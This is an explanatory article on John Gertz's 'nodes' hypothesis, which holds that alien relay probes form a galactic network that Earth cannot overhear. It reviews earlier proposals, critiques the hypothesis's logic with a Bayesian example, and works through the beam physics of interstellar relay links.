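# Gertz's nodes hypothesis: a network of probes as an answer to the Fermi paradox

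## The silent galaxy and what Gertz proposed

The nodes hypothesis is one of many proposed answers to the Fermi paradox, which asks why we see no sign of other civilizations when we expect our galaxy to hold many. On this view, civilizations exchange information through a network of uncrewed relay spacecraft, called nodes, and we hear nothing because Earth lies outside the narrow beams that join them. John Gertz proposed the idea in *Nodes* (2017), a four-page paper in the Journal of the British Interplanetary Society. Gertz is a businessman whose company, Zorro Productions, holds the rights to the film and television character Zorro. He is also an amateur astronomer who joined the board of the SETI Institute, a Californian research organization, and served as its chairman, according to The Space Review's review of his 2025 book, *Reinventing SETI*.

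### The paradox and the silence

The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950, "Where are they?" (as worded in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, 2018). According to Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" II*, Fermi supposed that interstellar travel was not feasible or that travelers had never found Earth, not that nobody exists. Twenty-five years later, the astronomer Michael Hart made the argument that now bears Fermi's name.

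Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He reasoned that if other civilizations existed, they would eventually have learned to travel between the stars and colonized the galaxy, much as people colonized the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist.

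Hart sorted the rival explanations of Fact A into four groups. One explanation is that interstellar travel is too hard, but Hart calculated that a fusion-powered ship could reach a tenth of the speed of light, and brake at its destination, if it set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel. Another is that others have not had time to get here. Hart replied that colonists moving from star to star at that speed would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or roughly twice that if they paused between voyages, and the galaxy is some ten billion years old. We would have to have appeared within two million years of the first starfaring species, which Hart thought a remarkable coincidence. A third explanation is that they came and left, but this does not explain why nobody came earlier or why nobody stayed.

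The remaining explanations rest on the habits of aliens, who might prefer contemplation, destroy themselves, or keep the Earth as a wildlife preserve. Hart replied that such an explanation works only if it holds for every civilization at every stage of its history. Any theory about how aliens prefer to communicate belongs in this group, including Gertz's. Hart concluded that we are probably the first civilization in the galaxy and that searching for radio messages is probably a waste of time and money. Jason Wright, an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University, calls Hart's argument the "most influential formulation of the Fermi Paradox", as quoted by Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight.

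Fact A concerns visitors. Astronomers also have a narrower puzzle, the Great Silence, which is that no one has found an artificial signal from space. The search for such signals, mostly by telescope, is called SETI (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence). It began in earnest in 1960, when Frank Drake pointed a radio telescope in West Virginia at two nearby stars. Writers often treat the two puzzles as one. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) uses both names for the same absence, and so does Gertz in his 2017 abstract. The puzzles are worth keeping apart because, even if the galaxy were full of signals we cannot detect, we might still expect someone to have come here.

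For the 1961 conference that followed his first search, Drake wrote down a formula to organize the discussion:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Here N is the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, and L is the number of years each stays detectable. Gertz (2021) goes through the other six factors in *The Drake Equation at 60*: the yearly rate at which Sun-like stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of Earth-like planets in each such system, the fraction of those planets with life, the fraction of those with a species able to transmit, and the fraction of those whose species tries to communicate. The product of these six is the number of new civilizations per year. N is that rate times L, so if civilizations are short-lived, few exist at any one time, even if many have existed in the past.

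### Networks before Gertz

The argument for messenger spacecraft already depended on L in the paper that introduced the idea. Ronald Bracewell, a radio astronomer at Stanford, wrote *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities* (1960) while Drake was preparing his first search. The plan then was to look for a beacon, a transmitter in a civilization's home system that sends signals to other stars to attract attention or convey information. Bracewell doubted that any civilization would build one. If the nearest advanced civilization were 100 light years away, about a thousand likely stars would lie within that distance of it. The civilization would have to run a thousand powerful transmitters for many years, and for nearly all of Earth's history nobody here could have received the signals.

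Bracewell thought it more likely that such a civilization would send a probe to each of the thousand stars. A probe, in this literature, is an uncrewed spacecraft sent to another star to observe and possibly to make contact. Each of Bracewell's probes would orbit its star at a distance where a planet could be temperate, draw power from the star, and listen for radio signals. When it picked some up, it would play them back, so that the inhabitants heard echoes delayed by seconds or minutes. If they repeated the echo, this would confirm that they had heard the probe, and it would begin its message.

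In the same paper, Bracewell expected advanced civilizations to be "probably already linked together" in a galaxy-wide chain of communication, dividing the search so that only our nearest neighbor would be trying to reach us. First contact would be our "induction" into the chain. He assumed that ten billion stars are likely to support life and that each needs five billion years, on average, to produce an advanced civilization. Two new ones would then appear each year, so the number existing at once (N) is twice their average lifetime in years (L). If they last five million years, there are ten million of them, the nearest is about 100 light years away, and they have ample time to link up. With a lifetime of only 500 years, there are a thousand, the nearest is 2,000 light years away, and a civilization dies before its first message arrives. Even then, Bracewell accepted that a few unusually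 long-lived civilizations might happen to lie close together and be in touch. He returned to the idea in his 1974 book *The Galactic Club*, according to Centauri Dreams' *Thinking about Bracewell Probes* (2026).

In *A novel SETI strategy targeting the solar focal regions* (2013), Michaël Gillon, an astronomer at the University of Liège, proposed a network of machines rather than a chain of civilizations like Bracewell's. He began with self-reproducing probes, which mine raw materials where they arrive, build copies of themselves and send the copies on to other stars. By estimates he cites, a single such probe and its copies could spread through the galaxy in a few hundred million years at most. But the probes would need to coordinate, and most of them could not usefully communicate with their home system because the distances are too great and the center of the galaxy blocks many lines of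 sight. Gillon therefore supposed that each probe would communicate with those around neighboring stars. Whatever one probe learned would spread through the whole network and be preserved there even if the original civilization collapsed.

Gertz proposed using stars as gravitational lenses to link the nodes. A star's gravity bends light and radio waves that pass close to it. The Sun focuses them along a line that begins at about 550 times the Earth-Sun distance. (Gillon thought 1,000 times was a better working figure, because the Sun's outer atmosphere scatters the signal.) A relay on that line, on the opposite side of the Sun from the star it was communicating with, would need only a modest antenna and little power. He cites a calculation that using the Sun and Alpha Centauri A together as lenses would strengthen a radio signal between them by a factor of about 10^16.

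Two years before Gertz's paper, Brian McConnell (2015) also proposed a network as an answer to the Fermi paradox. In *SETI*, an essay for the Centauri Dreams site, he described a galactic internet in which each civilization passes on its neighbors' messages. He credited the science writer Timothy Ferris, among others, for the idea. His main argument was about energy. A signal spreads out as it travels, so the energy needed to deliver it grows with the square of the distance. Sending it a distance W directly takes energy proportional to W². Sending it by relays spaced a distance d apart takes W/d hops, each using energy proportional to d², for a total proportional to W × d. The relayed message therefore takes d/W as much energy as the direct one, or one hundredth if civilizations are 1,000 light years apart in a galaxy 100,000 light years wide.

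McConnell suggested that such a network could help explain the silence, because its members would have little reason to run beacons. Each could listen for leakage from its own neighborhood, meaning radio, television and radar emissions that escape a planet but aren't meant for anyone in space, and reply only when it detected some. Knowledge from long-dead civilizations could continue to circulate. A reader commenting on the essay asked why the nodes should be only where civilizations live, and suggested putting one in every star system.

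Few of the ideas Gertz used were new. Gertz and Marcy (2022), in *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes*, name both Gillon and Gertz as sources of the idea that probes might act as communication nodes. Gertz added a specific role for the node and an explanation of the silence based on where the beams point. In McConnell's network the relays are civilizations, and Gillon's probes communicate mainly to coordinate their own exploration. Gertz's node is a local hub that looks after the stars around it and enrolls any civilization that appears there.

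### The hypothesis of 2017

In *ET Probes* (2016), Gertz argued that a civilization might prefer sending probes to our solar system over signaling from home, for reasons of cost, safety and lifespan. A year later, Gertz presented a related solution in which civilizations pool their knowledge in a system of nodes scattered throughout the galaxy. Each node explores and serves the nearby star systems. It records any non-technological life it finds and enlists newly emerged technological civilizations, such as ours, in the system.

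A new member receives information from its node and supplies information in return. The node passes this on to the nodes immediately next to it, which pass it on to theirs, so that news travels through the entire galaxy at nearly the speed of light. (That is still slow by human standards. A report from one edge of the galaxy would take about 100,000 years to reach the other.)

The node nearest to us would signal Earth when it detected our leakage, and until then we could not detect it directly. Earth is outside the narrow beams connecting that node to neighboring nodes and to the other civilizations it serves. Far more distant nodes are also transmitting, but the spillover from their beams is too weak by the time it reaches us. On this account, the galaxy is well connected, and we observe the Great Silence because Earth is not currently on one of the pathways.

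This explanation works only if the beams are narrow enough to miss us, the spillover is too faint for our telescopes to detect, and the nearest node either has not yet detected our signals or has not had time to answer.

### Later versions

Gertz made the timing explicit the following year in *ET Probes, Nodes, and Landbases* (2018), which combined three means of contact that writers had usually treated separately, namely beacons on home worlds, probes inside our solar system, and nodes farther away. He argued that each has flaws on its own and that a single system combining them would work better. He concluded that the network has thoroughly surveyed the Earth, that it will contact us in due course, that SETI beyond some 35 to 50 light years is futile, and, most boldly, that the quiet of the galaxy implies many civilizations under a system of governance.

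The distance limit follows from signal travel time. Earth's leakage has been spreading for roughly 70 to 100 years. A node can answer only after the leakage reaches it, and its answer takes just as long to come back, so any reply arriving today must have come from within half the distance the leakage has travelled, or about 35 to 50 light years. McConnell had reached a limit of 40 to 50 light years by the same reasoning.

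In *'Oumuamua and Scout ET Probes*, Gertz (2019) revised the scheme so that the nodes move. The revision was prompted by 'Oumuamua, the first known interstellar object to pass through the solar system, which he judged probably not to be a spacecraft. He noted that a Bracewell probe can give us a great deal of information but cannot send any back to its makers without a massive transmitter. A nearby node removes this problem. Since a spacecraft that both gathers and relays information serves as both probe and node, Gertz merged the two into the "cellular probe", named by analogy with the cell phone.

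Cellular probes come in two kinds. Resident probes stay with a single star or a small group of stars, spaced about as far apart as reliable communication allows. Scouts travel between stars in squadrons or lines, passing data from one to the next until it reaches a resident probe and enters the main network. A scout would swing past one star after another, gaining energy and changing course at each one. Gertz puts its top speed at 537 kilometers per second, above which it would escape the galaxy. At that speed, it would take about 2,400 years to travel the 4.3 light years from Earth to Alpha Centauri.

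With scouts, the network would need far fewer spacecraft than there are stars. Scouts could stop visiting uninteresting systems after a few passes and return to the others at long intervals. Gertz suggests perhaps one visit to Earth every 100,000 years, reasoning that until about 10,000 years ago nothing here changed fast enough to need closer watching. He also sketches a schedule based on how far life has developed, with a visit every 100 million years until oxygen builds up in the atmosphere, then one every million years, then more frequent visits or a permanent probe once large animals are expected. A scout that detected our leakage could release a smaller probe to stay behind, slow down and stay itself, or alert another scout that still had time to brake.

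This changes the explanation of the silence more than Gertz says. If scouts come 100,000 years apart and no resident probe was ever installed here, there may be nothing in the solar system now to detect us, and the narrow beams would explain less of the silence.

In the 2019 paper, Gertz also suggests that a club of civilizations may own the network, since one alone might not be able to maintain it. Helping with upkeep could be a condition of joining, so Earth might one day house data centers or build and launch replacement scouts. Gertz suggests that the network began when separate civilizations sent out probes in expanding spheres, and the probes linked up when they met. Every relay stores what passes through it, so the nodes become "galactic libraries" that keep growing whether the number of living contributors rises or falls.

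In his 2021 paper on the Drake equation, Gertz considered the extreme case of that last idea, in which all other civilizations are extinct but their self-repairing network still operates. Finding a node would therefore tell us very little about N. Gertz's civilizations need to survive only long enough to launch a network, whereas Bracewell's chain required long-lived ones. *The Search for Deliberate Interstellar SETI Signals May Be Futile* (Gertz, 2021), his second paper that year, described a "great Internet of communication probes" and suggested that the local probe might be able to act against a young civilization it judged dangerous.

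In a 2022 paper, Gertz and the astronomer Geoff Marcy considered the engineering of such a network. They favored large repeaters placed less than a light year apart between neighboring stars and linked by diffraction-limited beams, which are as narrow as their wavelength and the transmitter's width allow.

Gertz brought the argument to general readers in *Reinventing SETI* (Oxford University Press, 2025). According to The Space Review, Gertz again prefers robotic probes as the solution and suggests that they could be nodes in an interstellar network. One chapter attacks METI, the sending of messages from Earth to possible civilizations elsewhere. Another is titled "Fermi's faux paradox"; Gertz had proposed a solution to the paradox in a paper eight years earlier.

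## Does the argument explain the silence?

Gertz's explanation of the Great Silence comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A civilization that wants contact does better to send probes than to run a beacon.
2. Probes need relays to get their findings home.
3. Bystanders cannot overhear the relays.
4. The node nearest to us stays quiet until it has found us and studied us.
5. So we would hear nothing even if the galaxy were crowded.

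Whether probes need relays and whether we could overhear them are questions of physics. The other two premises are harder to check because they are about what civilizations and their machines would choose to do.

The argument also has a gap. If probes are the better choice, most civilizations might choose them, but we would hear nothing only if no civilization within range were running a beacon we would have noticed and none nearby were leaking enough radio for us to pick up. Astronomers may soon be able to test for leakage. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) cites an estimate that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope under construction, might detect a planet like ours from up to 650 light years away.

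### Beacons against probes

In his 2021 paper on deliberate signals, Gertz considered the problem from the sender's side. If aliens knew the Earth's age and, according to their models, a technological species took 4.5 billion years to evolve, give or take a billion, they would have had to start transmitting about a billion years ago to be sure of reaching us. They could never have stopped, whatever happened to their biology, politics or religion. They would also need to keep a transmitter pointed at us all the time, because searchers on Earth typically observe a star for ten minutes and return years later. If the aliens transmitted on the same schedule, the two would almost never coincide.

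A civilization 100 light years away must also have a receiver ready for a reply 200 years after it sends each message. It cannot know whether to keep the receiver pointed at us for a month, a year or longer, because we would need time to decode the message and decide what to say. It needs a receiver for every star on its list. In his 2019 paper, Gertz added that each receiver would have to be enormous, since a young civilization could probably send only a weak signal.

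We might not understand a message even if we received one. Gertz points out that we still cannot decode some ancient human languages, and aliens may not share our senses, let alone our interests. He imagines aliens mistaking the plaques on the Pioneer 10 and 11 spacecraft, which show naked human figures, one with a raised hand, for a declaration of war. A beacon also reveals its sender's position to anyone hostile, and the sender may be extinct before a reply arrives.

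A probe in our solar system would avoid most of this. It could learn our languages from our broadcasts (Gertz suggests *Sesame Street*), reach us with a small transmitter, keep its makers' location secret, and go on working after they died out.

The argument from cost is weaker than it looks. Zuckerman (2026), in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*, estimates that a determined sender would need to transmit to only about 600 planets. About 500,000 single Sun-like stars lie within 650 light years, and he takes 200,000 of them to be old enough for a technological species. Some 60,000 of those should have a potentially habitable rocky planet. He guesses that a tenth of these planets have life and that a tenth of those with life have both land and sea. An old civilization with large space telescopes would know which planets these were.

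Each transmitter would use 60 megawatts, which a solar collector 200 meters on a side could supply indefinitely from an orbit at half the Earth's distance from the Sun. Because the beam is narrow, the signal at Earth would be about ten billion times stronger than the faintest that current searches can detect. At radio wavelengths, the antenna array would have to be about 1,000 kilometers wide, but a civilization that can build a galactic network should be able to build one that large. The two guessed fractions could be badly wrong, though Zuckerman thinks the fraction of planets with life is more likely to be far too high than far too low. If it is too high, there would be even fewer targets.

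This doesn't address the danger or the mutual incomprehension. Nor does it answer a point Corbet makes independently of Gertz, that if a beacon has to run for about as long as a probe would take to cross the galaxy, a civilization might as well send the probe, which can return other kinds of information. So probes may well be the better choice, but a civilization that badly wanted to be heard could still afford to run a beacon.

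Some of Gertz's reasons would explain the silence even without a network. For instance, he suggests that aliens may think it fair to transmit weakly and leave the newcomer to build a huge telescope. In that case, we hear nothing because our telescopes are too small.

### One beacon would be enough

Hart's objection to explanations based on alien habits is that they take a motive that might suit one culture of one species and apply it to all of them. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) call this mistake the "monocultural fallacy" in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*. They repeat Hart's example of a planet orbiting Vega, whose inhabitants might have had no wish to visit Earth in 600,000 BC. Their descendants a thousand years later might have felt differently, and so might the inhabitants of Procyon or Sirius. Their list of explanations that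 fail this way includes a refusal to let "immature" species join an interstellar club.

The same objection applies to the preference for probes. A single civilization that preferred beacons, or a religious sect within one, could break the silence. It would not help Gertz to reply that there are too few civilizations for a dissenter to be likely. As Wright and colleagues note, that amounts to agreeing with Hart that intelligent life is rare.

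Gertz has two partial defenses. First, some of his reasons are physical, such as the 200-year wait for a reply, and apply to every species regardless of culture. Second, we might have missed a lone beacon. Wright and colleagues consider the failure of searches so far very weak evidence against communicating civilizations, because astronomers have covered so little of the possible range of signals. But if we could easily have missed the beacons, a galaxy full of them might also seem silent to us, and there would be less for the nodes to explain.

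Gertz's 2018 conclusion that the galaxy has a system of governance could be a stronger reply. If an authority forbade beacons, civilizations would not all have to choose silence independently. In his 2019 paper, Gertz mentions that advocates of METI had suggested a rule of roughly this kind, under which nobody may transmit to Earth until Earth deliberately transmits first. He adds that the rule might bind local probes too.

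This asks us to assume a good deal more:

- civilizations found each other and agreed on rules;
- the rules forbid private beacons, rather than merely offering something better;
- someone can enforce them, although news of an offense may take centuries to arrive;
- the arrangement has lasted, without a gap that we would have noticed.

Gertz supposes that a local probe might be able to enforce the rules by destroying a civilization it judged dangerous. His only argument that the rules exist is that the oldest civilizations may have had five billion years or more to devise a code of peaceful coexistence, which some writers call "metalaw". In a Gizmodo excerpt from his 2025 book, he makes this argument and leaves a blank space where the evidence about alien intentions should go. Even if each of the four assumptions had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that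 all four are true would be only about 41 percent.

A smaller authority might be enough for some purposes. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) considers the "zoo hypothesis", on which alien probes are watching us now. It answers the objection that every civilization would have to agree to leave us alone by suggesting that we might lie in just one civilization's zone of control. This helps Gertz explain the silence of our local node, because only one party has to keep quiet. It doesn't help explain the absence of beacons, because a signal from outside the zone would pass through it.

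### A node that waits

A nearby node would have had decades to study our television, but Gertz suggests that it may still be waiting for instructions. In Scientific American's *Maybe the Aliens Really Are Here* (2021), he gives the example of a probe that detected our early television signals in 1950 and reported to a base 150 light years away. The report would arrive in 2100. Even if the base replied at once, the probe could not receive instructions to contact us until 2250. Gertz says it might need the help because decoding another species' communication is hard. After decades of work by E. O. Wilson and other biologists, we understand only a little of how ants communicate.

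The network does not make first contact happen sooner in this example. Our television signals would have reached the base in 2100 without the probe's help, and a reply sent directly to Earth would also have arrived in 2250. The probe does allow a better conversation afterwards, in our own language and with almost no delay. Gertz also says that a fully autonomous probe could talk to us even if its makers were extinct. Such a probe would not need to wait for instructions, so something else would have to explain its silence.

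The example shows why the hypothesis is very hard to refute. It predicts silence in 2026 and would still predict it in 2249. If 2250 passed without a signal, the base might be 500 light years away, which would move the date to 2950. Gertz also doesn't specify how long the study should take or what the instructions will be. In the 2021 paper on deliberate signals, he allows that they might be to make contact, to keep watching or to destroy us.

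Particular versions of the hypothesis can still be ruled out. If a node at Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years away, had replied as soon as it detected our television, without consulting anyone else, its reply would have reached us by about 1959. We have heard nothing, so that version is wrong unless the node studied us for several decades before replying. Silence can count against the hypothesis only if someone specifies how far away the node is and how long it would wait to reply. Finding a node or probe would confirm at least part of the hypothesis.

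### Does silence imply many civilizations?

So far the claim has been that silence is compatible with a crowded galaxy. In 2018 Gertz went further and concluded that the galaxy's silence "paradoxically implies" that N is large. We can see the error in this inference by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence. We start with a probability for each possibility, multiply it by the chance of the evidence if that possibility were true, and scale the results so that they add up to one.

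For illustration, suppose the initial probabilities are 0.5 for an empty galaxy, 0.3 for a crowded and noisy one, and 0.2 for a crowded one with a hidden network. An empty galaxy is certain to be silent. Suppose also that the noisy galaxy has a 0.1 chance of seeming silent to us, and the networked one a 0.9 chance.

| Galaxy | Before | Chance of silence | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
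| Crowded and noisy | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Crowded and networked | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The probability of the network has risen from 0.20 to 0.25, and it is now six times as likely as the noisy crowd. But the probability of an empty galaxy has risen more, and the probability that the galaxy is crowded at all has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.3, which is the opposite of what Gertz concluded.

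The claim would fail with other starting numbers too. An empty galaxy makes silence certain, so silence can never favor the network over an empty galaxy. At best, if the network also made silence certain, the odds between the two would be unchanged.

The gain over the noisy crowd is less secure, because it depends on our searches being good enough to have caught the noise, which Wright and colleagues doubt. If a noisy galaxy had a 0.9 chance of seeming silent to us, the network's probability would fall slightly, to 0.19.

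The argument is stronger for someone who is already sure that the galaxy is crowded. That person can remove the first row, which raises the probability of the network from 0.40 to 0.86, and can treat the silence as good evidence that something is keeping everyone quiet. But their certainty that the galaxy is crowded has to come from something other than the silence.

Gertz's later work cannot provide evidence that N is large. In his 2021 paper on the Drake equation, he argues that we can determine N only by making contact and asking. He accepts that even finding a node would tell us little about N, so hearing nothing can't show that N is large.

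That paper abandons the Drake equation. Gertz drops or redefines its factors one at a time until only one is left, the probability of detecting aliens each time a telescope points at a patch of sky. He drops L, the length of time a civilization stays detectable, because a network could outlast its makers. He concedes that the remaining factor does not yield N, the number of detectable civilizations, either.

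Gertz's case against the star-formation rate in the Drake equation is less convincing. He says that N has nothing to do with how many stars formed last year, but the equation multiplies a yearly rate by a lifetime in years, just as multiplying births per year by life expectancy gives the size of a steady population. His point that star formation peaked about ten billion years ago is stronger, because the calculation assumes a steady rate.

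### The missing visitors

Narrow beams might explain why we hear nothing, but not why nobody has come, which was Hart's question. Gertz (2020), in *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)*, acknowledges the problem of why aliens who can send probes don't visit or colonize the Earth themselves. To answer it, he has to add an assumption to the hypothesis, either that living beings do not travel between stars or that probes are here and we haven't noticed them.

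Gertz argues that interstellar migration is virtually impossible for living beings. At the speed of Voyager 1, the journey to Barnard's Star, 5.9 light years away, would take more than 105,000 years, or about 4,200 human generations. A ship carrying a whole population would need shielding equivalent to three feet of concrete, near-perfect recycling, and an ecosystem that stayed in balance for millennia without outside supplies. Its society would also have to remember how to run the ship, and Gertz worries that some generation might burn its computer scientists as witches. Sending frozen embryos would save space, but robots would then have to gestate them and raise the children. He thinks even the death of its star need not drive a civilization out, because surviving near the dying star would be easier than leaving.

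If this is right, it applies to every species, so it avoids the monocultural fallacy. Wright and colleagues, however, see no fundamental physical obstacle to colony ships, whether these carry living colonists or only the machinery to grow them from embryos or genetic material. Gertz himself is inconsistent on this point. In his paper on the Drake equation, he complains that it ignores interstellar migration, by which one successful civilization might give rise to many more.

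The bigger difficulty is that Gertz deliberately leaves intelligent machines out of his argument. His network consists of machines that cross interstellar space and keep working for millions of years. If they can do that, Hart could ask why they haven't taken over the solar system.

Ćirković (2008) offers a possible answer in *Against the Empire*. He argues that civilizations that have outgrown biology would also lose the biological urge to spread, and would instead work on using nearby resources more efficiently. These "city-states" would still watch the galaxy closely, partly with small probes. Such probes would observe without colonizing, as Gertz's hypothesis requires, but the explanation again depends on every such civilization sharing a motive.

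The remaining possibility, that probes are here unnoticed, is not far-fetched. In *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011) conclude that we would probably have missed any small uncrewed probes because our searches have been so limited. Gillon estimates that the space within the outer edge of the Oort cloud, the distant shell of comets around the Sun, would fill 5 × 10^14 cubes each as wide as the Earth-Sun distance, and most of it is unexplored.

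Zuckerman, by contrast, thinks the lack of evidence for probes suggests that no alien civilization has passed within about 100 light years of us in the past few billion years. He is considering visitors who want to communicate, most plausibly with probes in orbit around the Earth. Gertz can reply that his probes are staying silent, but then his hypothesis requires silence from a machine in our own solar system as well as from distant stars.

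### Rejecting the paradox

In his 2025 book, Gertz no longer tries to solve the Fermi paradox but calls it false. According to Gizmodo's introduction to the excerpt, he asks readers to reject both the paradox and the Drake equation as outdated. Judging by the publisher's description, his reason is that living aliens cannot travel between the stars and have sent robots instead. If so, we should never have expected aliens to visit in person, and their absence is not a paradox.

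Robert Gray had already argued that the Fermi paradox is neither Fermi's nor a paradox. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Fermi Question* (2015), he noted that Fermi never published on the subject and that the term first appeared in print 27 years after the famous lunch, in a paper in the Journal of the British Interplanetary Society.

Calling the paradox false does not make the hypothesis any easier to support. It means assuming that interstellar travel is impossible for living beings, which Gertz had to argue for. It also removes much of the reason for proposing a network, which was meant to resolve the paradox.

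### A duller galaxy

Corbet's rival explanation, which he calls "mundanity", shares some elements with Gertz's. On this view, technology levels off not far above our own, and the galaxy holds a modest number of civilizations, perhaps 100,000 (a figure he admits is somewhat arbitrary). Nobody runs a powerful beacon for millions of years, because it would take too many resources for too little benefit. Nobody explores the whole galaxy either, because after meeting perhaps a hundred others at the same technological level, a civilization grows bored, and the risk that its self-reproducing probes will turn dangerous begins to outweigh what it might learn. Corbet calculates that probes spreading at a thousandth of the speed of light would reach that many civilizations in about two million years, after exploring out to some 1,800 light years.

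Corbet's explanation does not need a galactic network, shared rules or a node that is studying us. It still depends on every civilization giving up, which Corbet calls perhaps the weakest link. His figures also raise a problem. If 100,000 civilizations each explored a thousandth of the galaxy, together they would cover it a hundred times over, and some of their probes should have come here. His best answer is the suggestion that civilizations might detect each other's leaked signals and so have little reason to send probes at all.

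The two explanations make opposite predictions about the solar system. Corbet says that finding an alien artifact here would disprove his explanation, whereas it would be the best evidence yet for Gertz's. Corbet also expects that radio telescopes a generation or two beyond the Square Kilometre Array might pick up some civilization's leakage. Such a detection would fit his explanation better, but it would not refute Gertz's, which also includes civilizations that the network serves.

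## Could the network work, and would we overhear it?

Both of Gertz's premises about relays, that probes need them and that bystanders cannot overhear them, depend on how quickly a beam spreads. In a 2022 paper, Gertz and Marcy derived an equation for the maximum number of photons (particles of light) one spacecraft can deliver to another.

### How much a beam can carry

Even with perfect optics, light spreads out after it leaves a mirror or dish. Gertz and Marcy give the opening angle of a diffraction-limited beam, the narrowest possible, in radians, as

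θ = 2λ / (πD)

where λ is the wavelength and D is the width of the transmitter. After a distance d the beam is θd wide, so it lights up a circle with area

A = π(θd/2)² = λ²d² / (πD²)

The sender has an amount of energy E to spend on transmitting. Each photon costs hc/λ, where h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light, so the energy pays for Eλ/(hc) photons. Dividing this by the area A and by the transmitting time L gives the flux, which is the number of photons arriving per square meter per second:

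F = πED² / (hcLλd²)

(L here has nothing to do with the L in the Drake equation.) A receiver as wide as the transmitter has an area of πD²/4, so it collects photons at a rate of

π²ED⁴ / (4hcLλd²)

Doubling the distance therefore cuts the rate to a quarter, while doubling the width of both mirrors multiplies it by 16.

Gertz and Marcy's main example has mirrors one meter wide and infrared light with a wavelength of one micron. Its energy supply is 10 kilograms of matter converted entirely into energy. Used over 100 years, this delivers about 5 × 10⁷ photons per square meter per second at a distance of one light year. A one-meter receiver would collect about 40 million photons a second. Gertz and Marcy assume one bit per photon, which makes the link slower than many home internet connections. The transmission would take about 285 megawatts on average, and over the century it would use as much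 energy as the complete fission of about 11 tonnes of uranium.

The rate is probably about four times too high. Gertz and Marcy treat 2λ/(πD) as the full angle of the laser beam, but it is the angle from the beam's center to its edge. The usual formula for such a link, which appears in *Ultra-High-Resolution Astronomy with the Solar Gravitational Lens* (2026), gives a quarter of their rate. The rate depends on distance and mirror width in the same way in both formulas, so the comparisons between designs below are unaffected.

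Their second example has an arithmetic error. In it, a probe burns 100 kilograms of uranium-235 to send data to Alpha Centauri, where a receiver of one square meter catches 2 × 10¹³ photons. They call this roughly 20 terabytes, but at one bit per photon and eight bits per byte, it is 2.5 terabytes. The example also pairs the photon energy of ultraviolet light with the beam width of visible light. Their equation happens to give about 20 terabytes if we use visible light for both, and about 80 if we use ultraviolet.

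Gertz and Marcy conclude that such links are too slow for a probe with a whole planet to describe, but that depends on how much data it sends. Over a century, their main example would deliver about 200 terabytes to Alpha Centauri, even after the correction for beam width. Hippke (2019), in *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions*, puts a book at about a megabyte, so this is about 200 million books. At 100 light years, it would still be about 400,000 books. A probe that summarized its findings before sending them, as Gertz's does, could report a good deal without any relays. It would need relays to send much more than that, or to send it much farther.

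### Relays or bigger mirrors

Gertz and Marcy's remedy is a string of repeaters 0.01 light years apart, which would reach Alpha Centauri in about 430 hops. Each hop is 1/430 of the distance, so each link can carry 430², or about 185,000, times as much data as a direct link. But this assumes that every relay has as much energy as the original probe. If the relays share one probe's energy, the gain is only 430-fold, the same saving that McConnell found for relayed messages.

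Bigger mirrors would do as well:

| Link to Alpha Centauri | Data rate | Energy used |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 1-meter mirrors | 1 | 1 |
| 430 hops sharing one energy budget | 430 | 1 |
| Direct, 4.6-meter mirrors | 430 | 1 |
| 430 hops, each with a full budget | 185,000 | 430 |
| Direct, 21-meter mirrors | 185,000 | 1 |

The relays don't save mirror area. The chain needs 860 one-meter mirrors, a transmitter and a receiver for each of its 430 hops, and these have the same total area as the two 21-meter mirrors of a direct link. At the same data rate, the chain uses 430 times as much energy as the direct link and needs hundreds of extra spacecraft.

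A chain could still be cheaper if the cost of a mirror rises much faster than its area. Gertz and Marcy accept that nobody can work out the best spacing without knowing the costs. They also suggest that aliens might prefer large probes, perhaps the size of an asteroid, which would send ultraviolet light directly to sister probes at nearby stars. A small local probe, they add, might ask humans to transmit for it, since we have bigger telescopes and more energy. The probe would have to contact us first, so the network can't be working this way while we hear nothing.

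### Keeping a chain running

The first relay would be about 630 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. According to *Propulsion Trades for a 2035-2040 Solar Gravitational Lens Mission* (2026), sunlight slightly farther out is about 420,000 times weaker than at the Earth, and a spacecraft there must carry nuclear power. The other relays would be no better off, so every relay would have to bring all its energy with it.

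If a relay fails, its neighbors can skip it and communicate directly. The gap is then twice as long, so the data rate across it falls to a quarter, which limits the rate of the whole chain. Gertz and Marcy suggest that the surviving relays could spread out to even out the gaps, or that a probe could send the same message by several routes through different stars.

Replacing failed relays is a harder problem. Gertz and Marcy think that relays might cost no more than a luxury car, and that they should leave the solar system at little more than escape velocity, because dust is more dangerous to faster craft. At the speed of the Voyager probes, about 17 kilometers per second, a replacement would take about 38,000 years to reach the middle of the chain. Hippke thinks advanced probes might last ten to a hundred times as long as Voyager 2, which had then been working for 42 years. Even at the upper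 end of that range, one of the 430 relays would fail about every ten years, and a replacement would wear out long before it arrived. So the relays must either last far longer than Hippke expects or travel much faster than Gertz and Marcy recommend.

### Stars as lenses

Using stars as gravitational lenses would avoid both long chains and giant mirrors. In *Laser Communication with Proxima and Alpha Centauri using the Solar Gravitational Lens*, Marcy, Tellis and Wishnow (2021) list Gertz among those who had suggested it and write that such focusing might serve as the "fiber-optic conduit of a Galactic internet". A year later, Marcy and Gertz judged that it might be too difficult in practice.

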